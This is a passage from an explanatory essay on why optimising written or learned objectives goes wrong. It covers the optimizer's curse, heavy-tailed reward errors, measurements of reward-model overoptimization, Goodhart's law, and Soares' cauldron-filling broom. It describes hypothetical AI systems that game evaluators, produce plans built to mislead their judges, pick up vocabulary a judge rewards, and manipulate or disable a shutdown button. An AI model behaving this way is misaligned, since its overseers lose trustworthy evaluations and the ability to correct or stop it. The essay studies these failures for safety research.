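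Multiplied by a million, this comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Marklund and colleagues explain the two factors with a simplified case. They divide all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the objective before knowing which one. The agent then finds that group and chooses the outcome in it with the highest score. If only one outcome in a thousand is safe, the objective needs about 4 bits of information about that group for the agent's choice to be safe half of the time. Since any group could be the attainable one, the objective needs about 4 bits about each of the million.

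Half a megabyte is roughly the size of a novel in plain text, so the bound at these values is far from prohibitive. But if the designer supplies the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would have to make at least 4 million choices, because each conveys at most one bit.

The bound grows much faster with one of its factors than with the other:

| Baseline q | Attainability p | Minimum information |
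|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a quadrillion | 500 terabytes |

Making the baseline a billion times smaller raises the bound less than fivefold, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the baseline, whereas making attainability a million times smaller raises the bound a millionfold. The bound becomes prohibitive only if even the most attainable outcome is very unlikely to be within the agent's reach.

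Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for the coding agent. In their model, an outcome is a complete record of the prompts, data and logs that the agent will see. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their theorem requires only enough information to pick out a safe outcome, and by their own formula that amount depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits will do, however long each record is. The designer would need a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

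They could reply that safe outcomes really are that rare, because nearly every possible terabyte of data is noise that doesn't describe a working grid. That may be true, but a person can rule out all the noise with one short instruction, unless each record's value has to be specified separately.

### Whether outcomes have independent values

The theorem assumes this by treating the true value of each outcome as a separate random draw from the same distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The values of two grid records that differ by a single log entry would be as unrelated as the values of a normal day and a national blackout.

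Real preferences are highly structured. If a grid operator cares only about the hours of power lost and the money spent, a short formula covers every possible record. An objective can't contain more information about the operator's preferences than the preferences themselves do, so a half-megabyte bound couldn't apply here. Learning from examples also depends on this structure. If each outcome's value were independent of the others, we could learn nothing about the next outcome from a million comparisons, and a learned objective couldn't work even on slightly new cases.

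Marklund and colleagues address this limitation with a second theorem. They group the outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. An agent that learns the value of one outcome therefore knows the value of every outcome in that cell. The bound keeps its form, except that p is now the chance that a capable agent could reach at least one outcome in a cell.

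Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not make the bound much smaller, even though a large cell would seem easier to hit than a single point. They take the case in which each policy leads to one definite outcome, and they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then exactly as hard to reach as any outcome in it, so if attainability was one in a million before, it still is.

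The result depends on the added assumption, which is hard to believe for cells that contain many records. One such cell contains all the records in which the grid runs normally for a year. Whether the agent can bring about one particular record depends on the weather, equipment failures and what customers do, but a competent agent can nearly always bring about some record in the cell. Because the bound uses the most attainable cell, a single cell like this is enough to change the result. If a capable agent can reach it 90% of the time, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 4.4. This lower minimum doesn't show that a few bits are enough, but it means the theorem no longer gives a reason to think the task is hard.

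The grid example may contain such a cell. Marklund and colleagues say that if the agent does nothing, the electricity company keeps the value it gets from its present, human-run system, which is safe by their definition. Any agent can do nothing. They could answer that even an idle agent's outcomes differ in value from one environment to another and so belong in many cells. The size of the cells depends on what people value and how that varies, and neither theorem determines it.

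The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable. In practice, people often want more of what they have already produced, so a designer who describes familiar good outcomes also describes attainable ones. This makes the designer's task easier for familiar goals than for unprecedented ones, such as a cure that nobody knows how to make.

Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that the AI industry's present methods produce. They also note that developers usually stop training a system early and then freeze it, and that a frozen system isn't explicitly maximising such an objective when people use it. The theorem therefore describes an ideal maximiser more closely than current products. They also prove that, with a suitable proxy, sufficiently limited optimisation can do better than a harmless agent that achieves nothing. They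 leave the safety of frozen systems to future work.

Finally, the theorem applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Most of the 4 million bits in the trial calculation concern groups of outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. If the designer could wait until the agent had found the attainable group, about 4 bits would meet the same minimum. Someone would then have to judge the outcomes in that group before the agent brought about any of them.

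## How errors grow with the number of alternatives compared

A planner usually ranks its alternatives by estimates of their value, some too high and others too low. Even if these errors cancel out across all the alternatives, the one the planner picks tends to be overestimated, because an overestimated alternative is more likely to rank first. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that anyone who takes the highest estimate at face value will be disappointed on average.

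Suppose a firm compares three projects that would all break even. Its analyst estimates the profit from each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of $1 million. The highest of the three estimates averages $850,000, so on average the firm expects that much profit from a project that would make none. With 30 projects, the highest estimate averages about $2 million. The individual estimates are unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the largest.

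The disappointment shrinks when one alternative is clearly better than the rest, because the planner then tends to choose it for its true value rather than because of an overestimate. If the true values of three alternatives are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they are spaced two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These shortfalls come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error in their original article, which had reported 0.22 and 0.05.

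*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse inflates the forecast but doesn't make the decision a bad one. The firm with three worthless projects would have earned nothing whichever it chose.

### How much of a winning score is real

Usually the alternatives differ in true value as well. Let V be an alternative's true value, X the error and U = V + X its score. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An alternative with score u then has an expected true value of

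E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

The two variances are equal, so half of any score is real.

| Alternatives compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

When a planner compares a million alternatives instead of ten, its overestimate of the chosen alternative's value grows from 1.1 to 3.4. The true value of that alternative rises by the same amount, so the planner makes a better choice despite the larger error. Both grow slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of alternatives compared.

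The overestimate does harm when someone relies on the estimated value itself. For example, if adopting any alternative costs 3, the winner among 1,000 appears to make a profit of 1.6 but actually makes a loss of 0.7, so doing nothing would have been better.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can also lead to a worse choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on a rationality forum, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box is exact and reads 50. The labels on the other nine may be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so a planner that picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins when it could have had 50.

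### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate before comparing them, using Bayes' rule. The planner starts with a prior, which is what it would expect of an alternative before any analysis, and moves from there towards the estimate. When values and errors are both normal, with m as the prior average:

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

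Someone who expects a box to hold 45 coins, give or take 4, would correct the label of 60 to about 48 and choose the box that holds 50 instead. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which option wins.

The formula requires an accurate estimate of the variance of the planner's errors. Suppose the planner uses a variance of 1, as in the table, but the actual variance is 4. The winner among 1,000 alternatives then scores 7.2, which the planner halves to 3.6, but the true value is 1.4. Among a million, the corrected score is 5.4 and the true value is 2.2. The correction removes only part of the overestimate, and the remainder still grows with the number of alternatives, from 2.2 to 3.3.

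One reader of the forum post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that one such correction reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that makes the same kind of estimate thousands of times can learn how large its errors usually are, but a planner scoring an unfamiliar kind of plan has no such record. It can still estimate the leading alternative again from fresh data, whose errors don't favour the winner because they played no part in selecting it.

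### Errors with heavy tails

The even split between value and error also depends on the shape of the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. A standard normal error exceeds 3 about once in 740 cases and 6 about once in a billion. A distribution like this has a light tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1, one error in 9 exceeds 3 and one in 36 exceeds 6.

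Suppose true values still follow the bell curve. The expected true value of the winner depends on the errors as follows:

| Alternatives compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With a million alternatives, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically around 1,000, and it usually exceeds the next largest by hundreds. True values rarely exceed 5, so they have almost no influence on which alternative the planner chooses. The planner would do about as well by picking one at random, and would do better by comparing only ten.

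*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value, the expected true value of the options that pass returns to the average as the planner demands a higher score. If the errors are independent but have sufficiently light tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation loses all its benefit, not that it causes a disaster.

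Their main concern is a safeguard that developers use when they train language models on human feedback. The developers reward the model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour:

maximise E[U] − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of the model's outputs has moved, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). β sets the size of the penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the kind of output on which its score is trustworthy.

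Limiting a model's divergence from the original doesn't prevent inflated scores when the errors have a heavy tail. With the errors described above, an output whose score is inflated by more than a million occurs once in a trillion outputs. A model that learns to produce such outputs once in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to its average reward, while diverging from the original by less than 0.0002 nats. The other 99.999% of its outputs are unchanged, so their average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, some model always achieves an average reward as high as you like at a divergence as small as you like, though they don't claim that training will find it.

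Researchers also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. On text from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains, from strings that the chat model would almost never write. Both reward models were small by today's standards, and the search covered very little of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Heavy-tailed error in reward models therefore remains possible in theory, but these measurements did not find it. Heavy tails are common elsewhere, for example in financial returns.

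### Errors that favour bad alternatives

Errors that are independent of true value can make a search useless, but they don't make the winner worse than average. That happens only when large overestimates tend to occur in alternatives with low true value.

Suppose an evaluator scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, which triggers a defect and gets the top score despite having a true value of −5. The true values of all other answers follow a standard normal distribution.

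| Answers compared | Chance that a defective answer wins | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.7 |

A tester who compared ten answers at a time would see the defect about once in a thousand trials and could reasonably call the evaluator excellent. The same evaluator does more harm than good in a search over 10,000 answers. This happens without heavy tails or large random errors.

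Dependence between error and true value can also limit the benefit of a search in less obvious ways. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and the error is zero except for alternatives with values between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, so checking the average would reveal no bias. But the highest scores nearly all come from these middling alternatives, because only they can have a large error. As the required score rises, the winner's true value should tend to 1, rather than to 0 as the paper says, because alternatives just below 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. In either case, the benefit of the search stops growing.

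### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers often describe such failures with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these forms to language models and is the source of the two examples below about answer length.

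| Form | Why the score fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so the winner is partly lucky | The haulier with the fastest trial week happened to meet little traffic |
| Extremal | The score tracks value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Longer answers are usually better, but not when they are far longer than any the evaluator learned from |
| Causal | The score and the value have a common cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
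| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the score | A haulier that knows the firm times its vans at the gate signs in there and unloads hours later |

Regressional error appears as soon as there are two alternatives, and it grows as more are compared. Extremal error usually appears only after a long search, because a few ordinary alternatives are unlikely to include an extreme one. But an efficient algorithm can find an extreme alternative without trying many, as Dantzig's did when it produced a menu with 200 bouillon cubes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of language models. Early on, high scores go with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

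The causal form of error depends more on the kind of alternatives than on their number. If a planner chooses among answers that people wrote without padding, the long ones are more informative, and comparing thousands of them does no harm. Once the planner can add padding, one padded answer is enough to cause an error.

An adversary who understands the evaluator also needs only one alternative. A blind search needs about as many tries as the flaw is rare, as in the table of defective answers. (Plans that nobody foresaw, and plans that mislead the evaluator, raise problems of their own.)

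### OpenAI's measurements of 2022

Researchers had often seen language models score better while performing worse, but had seldom measured the effect carefully because doing so takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

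One method of optimisation was best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a request, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Its divergence from the model's ordinary output is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000, the largest number tested. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With d for the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

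best-of-n: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · ln d)

α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β how strongly the errors pull it down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

By these formulas, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best number of answers depends on the proxy, because α and β vary between proxies. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy and β was smaller for larger ones, so the gold reward peaked at a larger d with larger proxies. More training data also improved the gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

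Suppose the gain from best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 answers. Under the formula, the gain falls back to zero at four times that divergence, 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. The gain disappears slowly because each doubling of the number of answers adds only about 0.7 nats.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to have a similar effect, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation pressure under both methods.

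Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They prove that when values and errors are both normally distributed, regressional error alone can't make the gold reward fall as the proxy score rises. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their own theorems, which imply that optimisation would have kept helping if the errors had light tails and were independent of value. They therefore think that the answers with the largest errors also tended to be worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy tails, unlike their own.

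Unlike people, the gold model gave perfectly consistent labels. People also make mistakes about what they want, which creates a second gap between the score and the intended objective that the experiment leaves out. The language models came from the GPT-3 series, and Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. They warned against extrapolating the curves to models that can do so.

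### Later tests and run-time selection

Some newer training methods, called direct alignment algorithms, learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they over-optimise too. With GPT-4 judging which answers were better, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

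The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer based on a simple model, in which the values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, K as the limit on divergence, and every answer suitable for every request, they prove that

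gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

The second term in the minimum is the limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, contain no information about any others, so however hard the planner searches, its expected result is no better than the best of those 2M. This limit rises very slowly with M. Doubling it would require raising M to roughly the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about a trillion.

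Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per request. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for one in M.

The results support the dependence on a logarithm more strongly than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fit almost as well as the formula, at 99.0%. The 97% to 99% fit reported in the abstract covers only error-free labels. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95% or 96%, and ln M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. Their bound also levels off where the data runs out, so it explains why the reward stops rising but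 not why it falls. Like Marklund and colleagues, who use a similar model, they assume that the value of one answer gives no information about the value of another.

Best-of-n has also become a way to run language models without retraining them, as well as to study them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with changing the model's weights or its standing instructions. Run-time selection can return only what the model would sometimes have written anyway, so a small n gives some protection against rare exploits. Training, however, can make common a behaviour that was once too rare for any practical search to find.

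Wahi also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the rise and fall is one of four possible courses for run-time selection. True reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. For instance, an evaluator that adds 10 points to every score is badly wrong about each answer but ranks them all correctly, so more selection never lowers true reward. In Wahi's own case, a change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. Its precision at identifying defects, the actual task, neither improved nor declined.

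The 2022 pattern has reappeared under a different training method, and the 2026 results support the finding that better evaluators allow more useful optimisation. But the pattern need not hold for every proxy. All three sets of experiments used a model as the final judge, so the curves for human judgement could peak elsewhere.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and they call for a limit on how far general-purpose AI is optimised. The successful prediction from 1,000 answers to 60,000 counts against the strongest version of this claim. With a fixed method and a trusted measure of true reward, a developer can fit the curve on small searches and estimate where true reward will start to fall. But small searches can miss a rare defect. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, a curve fitted to searches of up to 100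 answers would show almost only improvement.

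## Plans nobody foresaw and plans that mislead the evaluator

A developer who tests enough answers will eventually find a defect that affects one in 10,000. More testing doesn't help if the bad plan never comes up in the tests, either because nobody thought of it or because the planner can't carry it out yet. A planner that understands its evaluator can also work out where the evaluator goes wrong, rather than finding a defect by chance. Both problems can arise even when the scores contain no random error.

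### The plans a designer can check

People who write an objective usually check it by imagining what would score well. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, explains how this check can fail. Let U be the stated objective and V the author's own standard of what is good. The author thinks of some plans, and the planner searches a larger set that includes them. An unforeseen maximum is a plan that the author didn't think of, that beats all the others on U and that is bad by V. The argument that an objective will do harm in this way has four premises:

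1. Of the plans the author thought of, plan A scores highest on U.
2. Plan A is good by V, so the author approves the objective.
3. Plan B, which the author didn't think of, scores higher on U than any other plan the planner can find.
4. Plan B is much worse by V than plan A.

If all four are true, a planner that maximises U will choose plan B. The first two describe an ordinary, sensible check, so the dispute is about the other two.

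The author is unlikely to have already thought of the plan with the highest score. Suppose the author imagines 100 plans, the planner compares a million that include them, and the imagined plans are no better on U than the rest. The chance that the winner is one of the 100 is then one in 10,000. The real chance is higher because authors don't imagine plans at random, but few people would pay for a planner that only found plans they had already thought of.

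It is less obvious that plan B will be bad. Plan B may be better, like the cheaper diet that the simplex method found in Stigler's data, and the purpose of a planner is to find such plans.

Arbital's reason for pessimism is that people search for plans that are attractive overall. Someone who tries to think of ways to produce smiles will think of ways that also make people happy. The imagined plans are a biased sample because nearly all of them are good by V, so they provide very little evidence of whether U scores good plans above bad ones. An author can reduce this bias by asking a colleague to propose the worst plan that would still score well.

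A listener did this unasked at a conference in 2009, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses. A good theory compresses many observations into a few laws, so he expected such an AI to do science and make art. During the questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros with a random key, and then reveals the key. Until the key appears, a megabyte of the device's output looks random and can't be compressed. Afterwards a line or two describes all of it, so the AI gains almost a megabyte of compression and can immediately start again. The example shows that a single critic can find, within one session, a plan that an objective's designer had overlooked. It doesn't show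 what a real planner would find, because nobody built either machine.

Arbital also argues that human values are too complex for any simple objective to capture. It compares the attempt to looking for a 1,000-byte program that prints roughly the text of *Hamlet*. This is a good argument against short formulas, but a weaker one against the much longer objectives that systems learn from millions of human judgements. Arbital warns, though, that a large learned objective can also have its maximum somewhere unexpected. The *Hamlet* comparison also sets a stricter standard than a planner needs, since an objective's errors do harm only when they rank a bad plan first.

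Like the author's list of plans, the planner's own list can be too short. During development, a planner may lack the tools, money or skill to carry out plan B, so it always chooses plan A and the objective looks sound. When it later gains what it lacked, it switches to plan B, even though nobody has changed the objective. Arbital calls this a context disaster. Repeating the original tests would not reveal the problem.

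### Whether the best plan is usually an extreme one

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* proposes that maximisation tends to favour strange plans, which would make an unforeseen plan more likely to be bad. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring plan to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where it satisfies the objective as written but looks nothing like what the objective's author had in mind.

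The standard example comes from Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, who suggested training AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill space with microscopic smiling faces. If the score counts faces and the amount of material is fixed, halving the height of each face makes room for eight times as many, so a planner scores highest by making the faces as small as physics allows. Maximizing the count causes this extreme result. A vague definition of a smile would not be enough, since a planner that picked one of the possible readings at random might well have picked an ordinary one.

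Arbital presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis that rests on two assumptions. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any ability can have almost any objective, so skilful planning does not by itself lead to what people meant. The second is that human values are too complex to write out in full. Arbital gives no figures for how often the best plan is extreme, and people naturally retell the examples that went wrong.

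If a linear program has a bounded set of alternatives, at least one of its best solutions is at a corner, where the limits alone determine every quantity. The cheapest diet of corn, milk and bread is at such a corner, and it is dull but not strange. It would be all bread only if both the limit on servings and the vitamin requirement were removed. So a best solution at the edge is normal in linear programs, and whether it looks strange depends on where the limits are set.

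Scores that curve can have their maximum in the middle. With ten units to divide between x and y, ln x + ln y is highest at five of each, and a score for room temperature can peak at a target of 20 degrees. But the more features a plan has, the more likely it is that at least one will be pushed to an extreme. Suppose a plan has 50 adjustable features, and each independently has a 5% chance of being one where going further always raises the score. The chance that the best plan pushes at least one feature to its limit is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

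People won't mind most of these extremes. For example, a van's planner might raise the tyre pressure to the top of the permitted range. Harm occurs only when the planner pushes something people care about further than they want and no limit stops it first. This combination is fairly rare in a route finder that chooses among three roads. It is much easier to imagine in a system that can buy things, write programs and hire people, because nobody has set limits on most of what it can change.

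### The broom and the cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, used the scene in a talk at Google, which became MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program with this objective:

score = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

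The program predicts how likely each action is to leave the cauldron full, searches for as long as it can, and takes the action with the highest expected score it has found. This score can't go above 1, and it seems as limited as the task. The flood wouldn't be surprising if the score had counted buckets, with 4,000 worth more than four.

Soares identifies two faults. First, the score omits nearly everything Mickey cares about besides a full cauldron. Mickey's own score might deduct 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death, and add 0.2 if the result is funny. Second, the broom maximises the expected score, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. The broom can nearly always raise that probability a little, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so it keeps finding uses for any spare time and water.

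Some invented figures show how the two faults interact. The last column includes Mickey's deduction for a flood.

| Action | Chance the cauldron is full | Chance of a flood | Broom's expected score | With the flood deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour four buckets and stop | 99.9% | 0% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep pouring all day | 99.99% | 50% | 0.9999 | −4.0001 |
| Build ten more brooms to guard the cauldron | 99.999% | 0% | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

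If the broom can choose only between stopping and pouring all day, it pours all day, for an extra 0.0009 of a point. With the flood deduction, it stops pouring after four buckets unless the chance of a flood from further pouring is below 9 in 100,000. But it still keeps working, because its best plan is now to build ten guards, which is absurd for a job that was already 99.9% certain to succeed.

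A deduction of 0.01 points for each new broom would rule out the guards, because all ten together add less than 0.001 to the expected score. A complete account of Mickey's preferences would include deductions like this for every kind of effort and disturbance, so in that sense the never-ending effort is also a result of missing terms. Soares is still right to treat the effort separately, because it explains why small omissions matter. If the broom stopped once the cauldron was probably full, it would stop before the missing flood deduction made a difference.

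The obvious safeguard is a button that suspends the broom. Soares first changes the scoring so that once someone has pressed the button, the broom gets 1 point for being suspended and nothing for a full cauldron. Suppose the broom expects 0.999 points from filling the cauldron and 0.9999 from being suspended. It then expects to score higher if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to scare Mickey into pressing it. If the broom expects more from filling the cauldron, it has a reason to keep him away from the button.

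Soares then adds a correction θ to the score for being suspended, equal to the best expected score from filling minus the best expected score from suspension. Here θ is −0.0009, which makes filling and suspension equally attractive. The broom now has no reason to influence Mickey's choice, but also no reason to keep the button working. It behaves as though the probability of a press were zero, and would accept an update that deleted the button's code as unused. Soares reported that MIRI had found no way to combine the two scores that would let the operator switch between them, give the system no reason to interfere, and make it protect the switch.

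The broom is a planner that chooses, from everything it can do, whatever gets the highest score under a written objective. A system that learned to do chores by copying people would probably fetch four buckets and stop. The thought experiment therefore describes a risk of a particular design, and applies to other systems only to the extent that they search for ever higher scores.

### Forbidding one bad plan at a time

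The workshop can flood again even after the owner takes the natural step of forbidding whatever caused the first flood. In a variation by Arbital, the owner forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine uses that material to build smaller machines, which build more machines, and the workshop floods again. When a rule excludes the best-scoring plan, the next best is often a similar plan with the same fault. Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Dantzig's program followed the same pattern when it replaced two pounds of bran with two pounds of molasses.

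Suppose the van's planner saves time by driving through a village at 100 kilometres an hour. The firm forbids speeds of 100 or more, and the planner chooses 99. Nearly all of the danger remains, because 99 is about as dangerous to the villagers as 100. A limit of 30 would work much better, because it rules out the whole range of dangerous speeds and the plans just below it are acceptable.

Rules work when they are based on what people care about. A rule written to exclude a single bad example fails, because similar plans still score well. To write a good rule, the author must also know what made the plan bad, which is easy for speeding and much harder for a plan that nobody has seen before.

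### Aiming at the evaluation

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued (at first with Garrett Baker) against a design in which one part of a system proposes plans with the sole aim of getting a high score from an evaluator. Unlike the problem in the cauldron example, his objection does not depend on terms missing from the objective function.

Suppose developers want diamonds, and they build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. For any plan,

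score = diamonds produced + evaluator's error

Overestimating a plan's output by one diamond raises its score as much as producing one more diamond would. If a plan leads the evaluator to predict a billion diamonds but produces none, the planner will prefer it to a plan that the evaluator accurately predicts will produce a million. Turner concludes that such a planner is aligned with the evaluation of diamonds rather than with diamonds, even when every part works as its designers intended.

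This is more serious than the optimizer's curse, in which overestimated plans win by luck, because here the planner looks for the overestimates. Turner suggests how it might mislead three different evaluators:

| Evaluator | How a plan could mislead it |
|---|---|
| People who study the plan for 5,000 years and write down a number | The plan contains something that confuses them, so they stop early and write down a huge number |
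| A formula that counts diamond crystals in a forecast of the world in 100 years | The plan exploits a mistake in the forecast, or makes something that the formula miscounts as diamond |
| A neural network's concept of a diamond, which responds more strongly to more diamonds | The plan makes objects that excite the concept more than real diamonds do |

None of these plans involves breaking into the evaluator and changing its output. The evaluator can be a calculation inside the planner itself. Turner does not object to using an evaluator to train a system, as long as the trained system does not end up pursuing the evaluator's score.

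Turner expects simple goals to be no safer than complicated ones. Planting flowers is easy to define, but an evaluator of flower-planting plans still has to resist every misleading plan a clever planner could devise. His personal estimate was about a 95% chance that developers would fail to train an evaluator that could withstand a planner of equal ability, and about a 90% chance even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent than the planner.

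One of Turner's critics pointed out, however, that an imperfect evaluator is good enough if it makes cheating a worse use of the planner's effort than doing the job. Suppose a real diamond takes 10 hours to make, an imitation takes one, and the planner has 100 hours. If the evaluator accepts every imitation, the planner scores 100 by making fakes and only 10 by making diamonds. If it rejects 95% of imitations, the fakes score only 5, so the planner makes diamonds. Making diamonds is the better plan as long as the evaluator rejects more than 90% of imitations.

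The weakness in this defence is that a developer would measure the 95% on imitations somebody had already thought of. If one in a thousand ways of making a fake gets past the evaluator every time, the average barely changes, but a planner that finds it will make 100 fakes that way. The critic's standard is the right one, and whether an evaluator meets it depends on how well the planner can search for the evaluator's mistakes.

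### An agent that values the diamonds

Turner's alternative is a system that cares about diamonds directly. He explains the difference with two children, one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and one who cares about working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the first child gets cleverer, he learns how his mother's judgement works. He may notice that she is attracted to the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher, so the boy spends more time near him and less on homework. With enough intelligence, the boy would look for whatever words or symbols produced the highest rating. The second child has no reason to do this, because fooling his mother is not a way of working hard.

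Turner suggests building the second kind of agent by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, so that it develops habits of thought that lead it to diamonds. He describes a value as an influence on decisions in certain situations, not a number to maximise, so a value can be slightly wrong without ruining the outcome. For example, one student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will study and probably do well.

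In his sketch, such an agent starts with no plan and generates five possible changes at a time. It adopts the first change that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. It never ranks every possible plan. The agent can also predict where a line of thought will lead, so if it expects that working on a certain kind of plan would only trick it into believing in diamonds that don't exist, it has a reason to think about something else.

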